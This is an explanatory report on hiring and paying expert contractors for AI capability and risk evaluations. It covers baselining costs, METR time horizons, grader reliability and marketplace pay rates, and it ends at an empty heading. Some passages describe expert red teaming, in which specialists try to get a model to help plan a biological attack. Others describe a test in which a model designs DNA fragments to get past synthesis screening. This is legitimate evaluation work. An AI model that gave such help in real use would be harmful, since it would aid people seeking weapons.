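# Recruiting and paying expert contractors for AI capability and risk evaluations

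## What expert contractors do in AI evaluations

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI model a series of tasks under set conditions, records what it does and scores the results. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, for example whether it can find the fault in a long computer program. Risk evaluations measure whether a model could do serious harm or help a person do it, for example by guiding a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. Developers rely on the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. Governments and outside researchers use them to check developers' claims and track how fast the technology improves.

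Few organisations that run AI evaluations have all the specialists they need on staff. Machine-learning engineers cannot judge whether advice on cell culture would work in the lab, or whether an accountant would approve a set of accounts. Organisations therefore bring in expert contractors, who are specialists that do limited work on an evaluation without becoming employees. They may be virologists, physicians, accountants or software engineers, and they work for a few hours or a few weeks.

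### Why a score needs a human comparison

A model's test score is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the questions are. Evaluators can compare it with a human baseline, which is the performance of people on the same tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, the leading model scored 43.8%, compared with a baseline of 22.1% for virologists answering questions within their own areas of expertise, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

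Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this baseline as a warning threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic considers a virology test score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

A human baseline also depends on the conditions under which people take the test. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduce benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, in which a model answers questions about images. Fifty-two of the reports gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. In the study's own test, participants got 66.9% of answers right when they saw each image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they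 liked. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people in the hurried condition, but only six did in the unhurried one. Most of the participants came from Prolific, an online service that supplies people for research studies, and the work needed no special training, but test conditions matter at least as much for experts. A claim that a model is "better than virologists" means little without knowing which virologists took the test, what they could look up and how long they had.

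### Five jobs

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to test whether a model could aid misuse: automated tests, probing by experts, and trials that compare people with and without access to the model. Outside specialists contribute to all three and to capability evaluations. Their work consists of five jobs, which require rather different people.

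One job for expert contractors is writing the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes a task in which the model must write a script to convert data from one format to another, working out the rules from a few example files. A task writer needs enough experience to know which problems matter in the field. The writer must then state the problem completely enough that a stranger can attempt it without asking questions, and devise a scoring rule that accepts every sound solution and rejects the rest.

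Tasks often fail because of their scoring rules. In one of Anthropic's risk evaluations, a model designs DNA fragments meant to get past the security checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic scoring may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not yield a working virus, and it plans to retire the test. Models cannot yet take over the work of designing evaluations. METR asked models to devise new ones, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

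A baseliner attempts the tasks so that the organisers can measure a human baseline. In one of the longer tasks that Kwa and colleagues describe, an engineer has about a working day to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The work suits people with current, practised skills who can start on an unfamiliar problem without preparation. Speed matters too, because METR asks its baseliners to finish as quickly as they can. They average about five years of relevant experience, but only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

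Graders judge model outputs that automatic checks can't adequately assess. In Mercor's *Business Domain Expert* listing, an accountant solves one realistic accounting task and then judges five attempts by AI models at the same task. The accountant ranks the five without ties, scores each from 0 to 100 and writes reasons that point to specific passages. There is no scoring guide or model answer. According to the listing, "Your professional judgment is the measurement." A good grader recognises sound work even when they would have used a different approach, applies the same standard from the first answer to the last, and can explain the verdict in writing. Graders don't need to solve tasks quickly, and a brilliant programmer who would make a good baseliner would still grade badly if they marked down every unfamiliar style.

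Graders sometimes have to estimate things that nobody has measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with Claude Mythos 5.2. The graders judged that the same reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, an estimate that only someone who has done such work can make. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, graders could not reliably tell the plans of specialist teams from those of generalist teams. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise. But graders who missed fine differences would have produced much the same result, and with five teams it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

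Probing a model for dangerous knowledge is usually called expert red teaming. A virologist, for example, plays an attacker, spends several hours trying to get the model to help plan a biological attack, and then rates how useful its help was. This takes persistence, some imagination and, above all, the knowledge to notice when a confident answer is wrong. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while others tended to carry them forward. The organiser must also be able to trust the expert with whatever the model produces.

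Anthropic's red teamers rate a model's help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer. Of the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it 0, so the choice of chemists matters on a panel this small. The biologists' median was 2. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision from outside, notes that red teaming by experts and non-experts provides most of the case that the model cannot replace the rare specialists needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon.

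The remaining job is to take part in an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model, or with different models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants with the models got further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis put their advantage on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could not settle whether the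 models gave a modest benefit, and it did not test the stronger models released since.

Results were very different for work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 57 novices answer biology questions and do programming tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that those with AI models were about 4.16 times as accurate as those without. This contrast is a large part of why evaluators pay people to do laboratory work, even though a written test would be far simpler to run.

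For trial participants, fitting the profile matters more than skill. Expertise can disqualify a person, since many trials measure what a novice could achieve. The computer-based study recruited 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy for its written questions, and 47 with a scientific or technical background and some programming experience for its coding tasks. Other trials do need specialists. OpenAI's 2024 study had 50 experts and 50 students, and an Anthropic trial of the same year had 30 experts. Participants also have to attend reliably and follow the rules. The laboratory trial had 39 four-hour sessions, and 128 of the 153 people attended at least 35. Four people in the internet-only group admitted to occasionally using AI tools.

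In this report, "uplift" means any improvement in what people can do when they have the model, but the word is not always used this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the UK government's AI institute has tied uplift studies to harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used the term for the improvement from one version of a model to the next.

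### The time horizon

Baseliners' working times are also used to calculate a model's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures in the field. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If a model completes nine in ten of the tasks that take skilled people 15 minutes, half of those that take an hour, and one in ten of those that take four hours, its 50% time horizon is one hour. The time the model itself spends on the tasks does not affect the measure.

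Kwa and colleagues calculate the 50% time horizon, h, by fitting a curve. For each task, they take the geometric mean of the successful baseliners' times, so times of 30 minutes and two hours give one hour. They then model the AI's chance of success as p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so p is one half.

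METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do whatever an office worker does in an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the hour is how long the work would take a newcomer, such as a freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project. On a small set of problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Baseliners also differ from one another. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the speed at which horizons grow was much less affected. As models improve, the tasks must also get longer, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities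 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones.

### Who hires, and by what route

Four kinds of organisation buy this work. AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI test their own models, usually before release. Non-profit evaluators such as METR test models from many companies, as do government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An Anthropic system card from February 2026 lists red teaming with CAISI alongside the company's own uplift trials. Academic groups, such as the California Institute of Technology group that ran the image study, tend to work on evaluation methods.

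A buyer can contract people directly, as METR does with its baseliners. The buyer then controls who is selected and how, but also has to find them. Talent marketplaces, such as Mercor, recruit experts and supply their work to AI developers and evaluators. Specialist firms sell something closer to a finished product, such as a set of tasks, a panel of red teamers or a completed round of grading. Anthropic developed its long virology tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Another specialist firm, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, provided a task in designing RNA sequences that it had already given to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Dyno had been building that record since 2018, and no buyer could build a comparable one in the weeks before a release.

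Buyers often mix these routes within one study. In a 2025 Anthropic trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited the participants from two marketplaces, SepalAI and Mercor, and had Deloitte grade the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

### Evaluation work and training data

Experts do much of the same work for evaluations as they do to produce training data. In both cases a specialist writes a problem, solves it or marks someone else's answer. Developers use training data to change the model so that it does better on such problems, whereas an evaluation measures the model without changing it. Evaluators have to keep test questions out of the training data, because a model that has trained on those questions may score well from memory.

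Evaluations also need different contractors from those who do training work. In the listing for its accounting study, Mercor describes the study as a one-time exercise and "not ongoing production work". It bars anyone who has worked on a project called Alchemy or seen the project's source data, because it says prior exposure would invalidate the study. It also forbids the use of AI at every stage. In the same listing, Mercor presents its main business as helping AI laboratories train their models with human expertise. The same marketplaces, and often the same people, do both training and evaluation work. An evaluator who hires through a marketplace should therefore ask candidates what they have worked on before, and should expect some incomplete answers, since confidentiality agreements like the one Mercor requires for this study may prevent them from saying.

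## Estimating how many expert hours an evaluation needs

An organiser can most easily estimate how much expert time to buy when everyone works for a fixed period. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. Some used Claude Fable 5 and others used the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR found that people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because each participant works for eight hours however well they do, a trial like this with ten participants would need 80 expert hours.

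Laboratory work takes far more time. The trial by Hong and colleagues offered its participants almost 24,000 hours of sessions in all.

Human baselines are harder to budget for, because some attempts fail and the organiser still has to pay for them.

### The cost formula

For a human baseline, the cost of contractors' time is:

cost = tasks × (usable attempts wanted per task ÷ usable share of attempts) × hours per attempt × hourly rate + bonuses

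An attempt is usable if the baseliner solved the task and followed the rules, for example by not using forbidden AI tools. The number of attempts to buy is the number of usable attempts wanted divided by the share of attempts that are usable. If half are usable, an organiser who wants three usable attempts needs to buy six.

If 62% of attempts are usable, an organiser who wants three usable times for a 16-hour task needs about 4.8 attempts, or 77 hours of work. The 62% comes from the time-horizon study by Kwa and colleagues, who kept 286 of about 460 attempts at tasks from HCAST, a collection of problems in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning.

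METR also pays its baseliners bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. Suppose the hourly rate is $100, each success earns $50 per hour of the task's average completion time, and the fastest person earns another $100 per hour of that average. Hourly pay then comes to about $7,700, the three success bonuses to $2,400 and the speed bonus to $1,600, for a total of roughly $11,700 for one task.

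The 62% is the least certain number in this budget. Some of the attempts that Kwa and colleagues left out were at HCAST tasks their study did not use, so the share of good attempts at the tasks they did use may have been higher. But in their main text they also report 286 successes in 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research problems, which is only 51%. The success rate on longer tasks was often below half. Some people lacked the expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons. The bonuses may have made this worse, since a struggling baseliner could earn more by guessing quickly and moving on to another task.

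The cost of the 16-hour task rises quickly as the usable share falls:

| Usable share | Attempts needed | Hours | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 4.8 | 77 | $11,700 |
| 50% | 6 | 96 | $13,600 |
| One third | 9 | 144 | $18,400 |
| 25% | 12 | 192 | $23,200 |

For a task of this length, 50% or one third is a safer guess than 62%, because people are unlikely to finish two days of work as reliably as an afternoon's. METR paid its baseliners for up to eight hours on a task, and according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less.

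The budget is also based on failed attempts lasting as long as successful ones. The cost in the first row drops to about $9,500 if people who fail give up after four hours, and rises if they continue well past 16 hours. An organiser should therefore set a limit on paid hours before work starts.

The figure of 4.8 attempts is the average if the organiser hires people one after another and stops at the third usable attempt. Running the attempts in parallel is faster but requires extra attempts. If each attempt has a 62% chance of being usable, independently of the others, five attempts will produce at least three usable ones 72% of the time, and seven will do so 92% of the time.

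Published task lengths are a slightly misleading guide to hours per attempt. METR publishes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, but the wage bill depends on the ordinary average. If three people take 8, 16 and 32 hours, the geometric mean is 16 hours, but the organiser pays for 56 hours, or nearly 19 per person.

METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Clearer instructions would make these tasks cheaper to time, and the times would better reflect the work itself.

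The study by Kwa and colleagues used over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. METR's own employees made 249 of the attempts, on tasks that took seconds, so nearly all the hours went into the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench. That is almost nine hours of work for each success. At $100 an hour, the study's total hours would cost about $250,000 before bonuses.

### Costs outside the formula

Baselining also takes staff time. METR records baseliners' screens and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating. Someone also has to solve each task at least once to confirm that it is possible. In-house staff made many of these attempts, which do not count towards the human baseline.

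Tasks without automatic scoring also need graders, and hiring cheaper graders can cost more overall. METR had contractors and the maintainers of its code score solutions to problems in that code. Contractors took an average of 8 minutes per solution, compared with 3.5 for maintainers. Contractors' scores also agreed with one another much less, with correlations of 50–60%, compared with 88–91% for maintainers.

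An organiser can make up for unreliable graders by averaging the scores of several. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, gives the number of graders needed. If one grader's scores correlate with another's at r, and the target reliability is R, the number is R(1 − r) ÷ r(1 − R). With r at 0.55 and R at 0.9, it would take about seven contractors to match one maintainer, if the contractors' errors are independent. Seven contractors would spend nearly an hour in total on a solution that a maintainer could score in 3.5 minutes.

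### Where the measured times run out

Measured human completion times are hardest to obtain for the longest tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the 14 in the earlier set.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of all 228 tasks rely on an expert's time estimate instead of measured times. In the original study, 21 of 169 tasks (12%) did. Some tasks had no measured times, and for others METR judged the measurements invalid, for instance because too few people succeeded.

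Measuring the 26 unmeasured long tasks would be possible but expensive. If they averaged 16 hours, three usable attempts at each would cost about $300,000 on the terms of the worked example, or about $480,000 if one third of attempts were usable.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a multi-week task of 160 hours would cost at least $8,000. If half of all attempts were usable, getting three usable ones would take six attempts, or 960 hours, and cost $48,000 at the minimum rate, without bonuses. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough people, since many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to make time.

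Yet a few long tasks can change the result a lot. METR's estimate of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a wide confidence interval, from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do many of the hardest tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. Another long task is therefore worth much more to the evaluator than another one-hour task, even if it costs many times as much.

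Dividing a long task among several people could save money. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that this becomes easier as tasks get longer. It makes no sense to split up an hour of debugging, but a month-long software project can usually be divided into parts that people work on at the same time. Cotra, who works at METR, mentions a colleague's proposal to measure a task's difficulty by how many days or weeks a large team would need, instead of how long one person would take.

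Splitting a long task among several experts makes recruiting easier, because ten people with two spare days each are easier to find than one person with a free month. A failure would also waste two days instead of four weeks. But Cotra suggests that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for people who can't see the whole might take two months. If the organisers do the splitting and don't count it in the human time, their estimate of the task's length will be too low.

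METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks with estimated human times and more open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's researchers had to score the evaluations that models designed. Work like this requires experts to judge the quality of what the models produce, in addition to timing people on the tasks. The organiser should budget graders' hours for every model tested, whereas a human time can be measured once and used for all of them.

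### How much errors in human times matter

METR's calculation treats the time a human needs for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler repeated the analysis in November 2026 and added three sources of uncertainty: some tasks have only a few successful attempts, some people failed, and some times are estimates because nobody succeeded. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. Confidence intervals for the horizons themselves widened by 14%.

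The larger danger is an error that affects all the tasks in the same direction, as would happen if, for example, METR had recruited unusually fast programmers. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error of this kind as large as the usual spread between people would put the measured horizon off by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then really be 17 or 92 hours, depending on the direction of the error.

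Such an error would not change the doubling time. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor as well, so the line on a logarithmic chart moves up but keeps the same slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, and horizons have doubled roughly every 131 days since 2023, according to METR's January 2026 figures. The estimated date at which models reach a given horizon would therefore be off by about five months.

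How many expert hours to buy depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer. An evaluator who wants to know how fast models are improving needs only rough measurements of how long tasks take people, as long as they are inaccurate in the same way for short and long tasks. Someone who has promised to add safeguards when a model reaches a 40-hour horizon needs much more accurate measurements.

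Each extra attempt at the same task improves the time estimate less than the one before. Suppose the factor of 2.3 is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. One person's time is then typically within a factor of 2.3 of what people in general would take. The average of three people's times is typically within a factor of 1.6, and the average of twelve, at four times the cost, is within 1.3.

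Random errors on different tasks also partly cancel out, which is why ErnestScribbler's confidence intervals grew so little. Nguyen and Fithian say that METR typically has about four attempts at each task. Once an evaluation has three or four attempts per task, the next dollar is probably better spent on another task. However, neither more tasks nor more attempts by the same kind of people will correct a bias in who the baseliners are.

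Timing more people would also do little for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found almost no relationship in this range between how long tasks take humans and how hard they are for AI models, though they found a clear one elsewhere. Hiring more people would not change this, because it is a property of the tasks. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both have improved tenfold.

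Failed attempts deserve more attention than they usually get, because leaving them out can make a task seem shorter than it is. METR's main method averages only successful times, so it excludes someone who would have needed 20 hours but gave up after 10. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises models' time horizons by 28–47%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes a similar correction by treating tasks as longer when fewer people succeed at them. The organiser has already paid for the failed attempts, so they lose nothing by recording how long each one lasted and why it ended.

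Some failures don't show that a task is hard, though. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their baseliners in the same way as for models, it was only about 1.5 hours, even though METR was willing to pay for eight. They think this is too low because many people seem to have given up for pay-related reasons. A correction that treated all these failures as signs of difficulty would overcorrect.

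METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would make the hard tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. This error would grow with task length, so it could change the doubling time as well as the horizons. The possible bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it. A new evaluation can avoid the problem by assigning people to tasks at random within their field, or can at least record who attempted what.

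### When the price of labour enters the result

In most evaluations, the hourly rate affects only the budget, but it also affects the result when evaluators compare people and models by cost. METR's expenditure horizon, for instance, assumes that labour costs $150 an hour. At that rate, 16 hours of human work are worth $2,400, while at $100 an hour the same work is worth $1,600.

Who does a task can affect its cost more than the hourly rate does. In one problem from METR's own code, a maintainer took 5 minutes to make a correction and a contractor took 81. At $150 an hour, the maintainer's correction would cost $12.50 and the contractor's just over $200. A model that made the same correction for $50 would save money if it replaced the contractor but not if it replaced the maintainer.

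Kwa and colleagues point out that a model saves money only if its total cost, including the review of its solutions, is lower than the cost of paying a maintainer to do the job. At $150 an hour, an average 3.5-minute review costs $8.75, which is most of what the five-minute correction was worth. If the model succeeds only half the time, reviewing its attempts costs more than doing the work by hand. Published comparisons of this kind should state the hourly rate and whose hours it covers, so that readers can redo the calculation with their own figures.

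### Cheaper substitutes

The most common substitute for a measured time is a staff estimate. When a task has no successful baseline, METR estimates its length from similar tasks and from the attempts people made while checking that the task worked. This costs almost nothing extra, and the staff know the tasks well. But people who know how to solve a problem can easily forget how long a newcomer would take to work it out. An estimate also doesn't show how much completion times vary between people. METR changed the human times of 26 existing tasks in its January 2026 revision.

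Adding tasks with estimated times can also make a result look more certain than it is. In the January revision, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' attempts, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. The calculation does not account for errors in the human times, and most of the new long tasks had only estimated times.

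SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, shows how estimates can distort a trend. Its human times come from annotators, who judged how long each problem would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Using these times, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks over a similar period. The annotators underestimated contractors' times most on the easiest problems, which would make weaker models' horizons too short and exaggerate later progress. A uniform error would not have changed the doubling time, and nobody could have detected this uneven one without timing some people.

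Asking a language model for the estimates is cheaper still. *weirdml time horizons* used this method on a different set of tasks and found that horizons doubled roughly every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. METR's two sets of tasks give doubling times of 165 and 131 days for the period since 2023. These are closer to the post's result than the seven months it cites from METR, which covers the years since 2019.

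Model estimates are therefore promising as a quick check on a trend, but much less useful for deciding how long a particular task takes. *weirdml time horizons* acknowledges that some patterns in its results may come from the estimates themselves. The estimates could also be circular. If a language model judges a task to be long because language models often fail at it, the estimates will predict models' success very well but be a poor guide to how long people take.

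Another approach is to fix the hours and measure what people achieve. On RE-Bench, METR gave baseliners eight hours and told them to get the best score they could. It set the standard for models at the average score of people who worked seven to nine hours. The organiser knows the cost in advance, because a low score is as useful as a high one. Three people working for eight hours each at $100 an hour cost $2,400. This method cannot show how much longer people would need to reach a higher score. The RE-Bench baseliners could also use AI tools, which may have raised the standard.

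Most organisers who need long tasks will end up mixing measured and estimated times. METR marks whether people attempted every task in a benchmark or whether the times are only approximate, and every organiser could do the same. Organisers could also check their estimates by choosing a few long tasks at random, having staff write down how long each will take, and then paying people to do the tasks. If staff guess 16 hours and the baseliners take 24, the other estimates are probably too low as well. The five long tasks that METR has measured are a poor sample for this check, because tasks are more likely to have measured times if people managed to finish them.

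## What experts are paid, as advertised and as received

Three usable attempts at a 16-hour task cost roughly $11,700 with bonuses if baseliners earn $100 an hour. Mercor advertised close to that rate for experienced software specialists in mid-2026. Advertised rates were lower for generalists, business specialists and biologists, and much higher for some physicists and lawyers. An advertised rate is the hourly pay stated in a job listing. Contractors often earn less for each hour they actually spend, and buyers who go through a marketplace pay more.

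### Going rates in late 2026

A marketplace's own listings are the best evidence of what it offers because they describe the work, required experience and terms as well as the rate. Mercor advertised $60–80 an hour for accountants and other business specialists to judge AI models' work in the evaluation pilot. On the science job board jobRxiv, it offered software and data specialists $90–110 an hour to write benchmark tasks, each with a correct answer and a scoring guide. Applicants for that work needed at least three years' experience and had to commit to 15–20 hours a week.

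For its *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* role, Mercor offers $50–60 to postgraduate students and people with two or three years' experience, who write research questions and answers for an AI developer. It offers $30–100 for its *Generalist Annotator* role, which involves evaluation projects, but that range is too wide to help applicants much.

The highest rates come from news reports. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists hourly rates of $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. These jobs are mainly in training models, but evaluators recruit from the same pool.

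The table's figures for physicians and red teamers are medians from AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily compilation of advertisements for roles on many platforms.

| Field | Buyer and work | Hourly rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | AI developer, through Mercor; research questions | $50–60 | October 2026 | Mercor |
| Generalist annotators | Mercor; evaluation projects | $30–100 | August 2026 | Mercor |
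| Business specialists | Mercor; evaluation pilot | $60–80 | August 2026 | Mercor |
| Biologists and social scientists with doctorates | Mercor; work not specified | $60–70 | January 2026 | Mercor |
| Engineers and astrophysicists | Marketplace; scientific software and evaluation design | $70–100 | June 2026 | Mercor page on jobRxiv |
| Software and data specialists | Mercor; benchmark tasks | $90–110 | June 2026 | Mercor |
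| Software engineers | AI developers, through recruiters; training | up to $120 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Programmers | METR, a non-profit; human baselines | at least $50 | 2026 | Lee |
| Condensed matter physicists | AI developers, through recruiters; training | $170 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Civil rights attorneys | AI developers, through recruiters; training | up to $400 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
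| Physicians and nurses | 15 platforms; mostly training | $37–180 (lowest and highest platform medians) | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Red teamers, all subjects | Platforms hiring US residents | $90 (median) | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |

METR's figure is a minimum and excludes bonuses, while the figures for attorneys and software engineers in news reports are maximums. The gap between METR and the AI developers is therefore smaller than it looks. Academic groups can also find specialists on Prolific, which supplied most of the participants in the image study by Kang and colleagues. Experts now make up 30% of Prolific's participants, according to PYMNTS.

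### How much the platform matters

AITraining.jobs calculated that on 4 December 2026, for roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, the median rate was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. For red teaming and AI safety, the median ranged from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery.

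Some of this spread comes from the categories, since one platform's "law, medicine and finance" roles may be mostly for surgeons and another's mostly for bookkeepers. Location also matters. Across roles in all countries, median rates ran from $30 to $110 for software work and from $18 to $180 for finance and accounting, but platforms that hire mainly in poorer countries can offer much less.

The compilation also counts advertisements, not people hired or hours worked. A listing that leads to no hires counts as much as one that leads to a hundred. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) includes several roles posted nine months earlier and one over a year old. Of its 350 open coding roles, 54 state no hourly rate. The site may also earn a commission when a reader signs up through its links, which gives it a reason to make the work look attractive.

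Even so, its figures are a useful check on the news reports. Coding roles were typically advertised at $35–140 an hour, with a median of $60, half the reports' $120 maximum. An organiser who offers software engineers $60 an hour will find people, but will probably struggle to get the experience that Mercor pays $90–110 for.

### Why contractors receive less

Effective hourly pay is everything a contractor receives divided by all the hours spent, including unpaid ones. It can be well below the advertised rate even when the buyer honours every term of the contract.

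Some listings are misleading about what the rate covers. The heading of Mercor's *Civil Rights Attorney* listing on the job site Legal.io gives the pay as $1,750–2,150 an hour, but the text below it states that this is the pay per task. The task is to build a realistic digital workspace, with case memos, pleadings, policy briefs and email threads. A lawyer who finished in five hours would earn $350–430 an hour, one who took 20 hours would earn $88–108, and one who took 40 would earn $44–54.

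Applying for work usually takes some unpaid time. For its generalist project, Mercor asks for a résumé and a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer, then pays applicants for a short assessment. For the software project, it asks for an interview in the applicant's field and proof of the right to work, but applicants can reuse completed steps when they apply for other roles. One application takes little unpaid time, but the time adds up for someone who applies to many projects and is accepted for few.

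Unpaid training and reading time can substantially reduce a contractor's hourly pay. A former worker for Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, claimed in a lawsuit that she typically worked about ten hours a day and was paid for five, partly because the company did not pay for training or for reading instructions. Reading time matters most on short tasks, where METR's baseliners spent much of their time reading. A contractor who spends half the time reading and isn't paid for it earns half the advertised rate.

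Time caps can also lower the effective hourly rate. Mercor's business pilot allows up to 13 hours: 3 to 10 for solving the task, about two for ranking and scoring the models' attempts, and about one for feedback. At $60–80 an hour, the maximum pay is therefore $780–1,040. Someone who needed 14 hours to solve the task would work 17 hours in total. If Mercor paid for only 13 of them, a rate of $80 an hour would fall to about $61.

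Contractors may also get fewer hours than they hoped. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) notes that the listings do not show how consistently people can get paid work. One contractor with years of experience was still searching several platforms for open projects, while a radiologist earned about as much in an hour as that contractor earned in a week.

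*The Horizon of Expertise*, published by Mercor investor Felicis around the time of Mercor's October 2025 funding round, reports that Mercor paid over $1.5 million a day to 30,000 experts, an average of roughly $350 per person per week. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, puts average earnings at more than $85 an hour, so the average expert would have had about four paid hours a week. Mercor's listings mention 10 to 20. Some people undoubtedly worked full weeks, so many others had almost no paid work.

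Projects can also end without much warning. Under Mercor's listings for generalists and business specialists, projects can be "extended, shortened, or concluded early". In late 2025, Mercor ended a project called Musen, in which workers analysed videos for Meta. The workers had expected it to last until December, and some had already faced pauses and cuts to their promised hours, according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*.

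Mercor then offered Musen workers a very similar project, Nova, at a lower rate. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Musen had about 5,000 workers at its peak and paid a base rate of $21 an hour, while Nova started at $16. In an email, Mercor justified the cut by promising steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. Someone who had worked 20 hours a week on Musen would need more than 26 on Nova to earn the same. Musen was general labelling work rather than expert work, but Mercor's expert contracts also let it end a project early.

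Contractors lose a larger share of their pay to tax than employees do. In the United States, employees and employers each pay 7.65% of wages towards Social Security and Medicare, the public pension and health programmes. Contractors pay both halves, which comes to about 14.1% of net earnings after a small adjustment. On $100 an hour, the difference is about $6.50. The difference is smaller for people whose salaries already exceed the annual limit for Social Security tax, as many physicians' salaries do.

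Two listings with the same advertised rate can be worth different amounts. In June 2026, Mercor's page on jobRxiv listed several contractor roles at $70–100 an hour and a "W2" role for science researchers at the same rate. W-2 is the tax form for employees, so the employer would pay half of the payroll tax in that role. Contractors also usually have to buy their own equipment, and one generalist project accepts only people who own a recent Mac.

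### From $90 an hour to effective hourly pay

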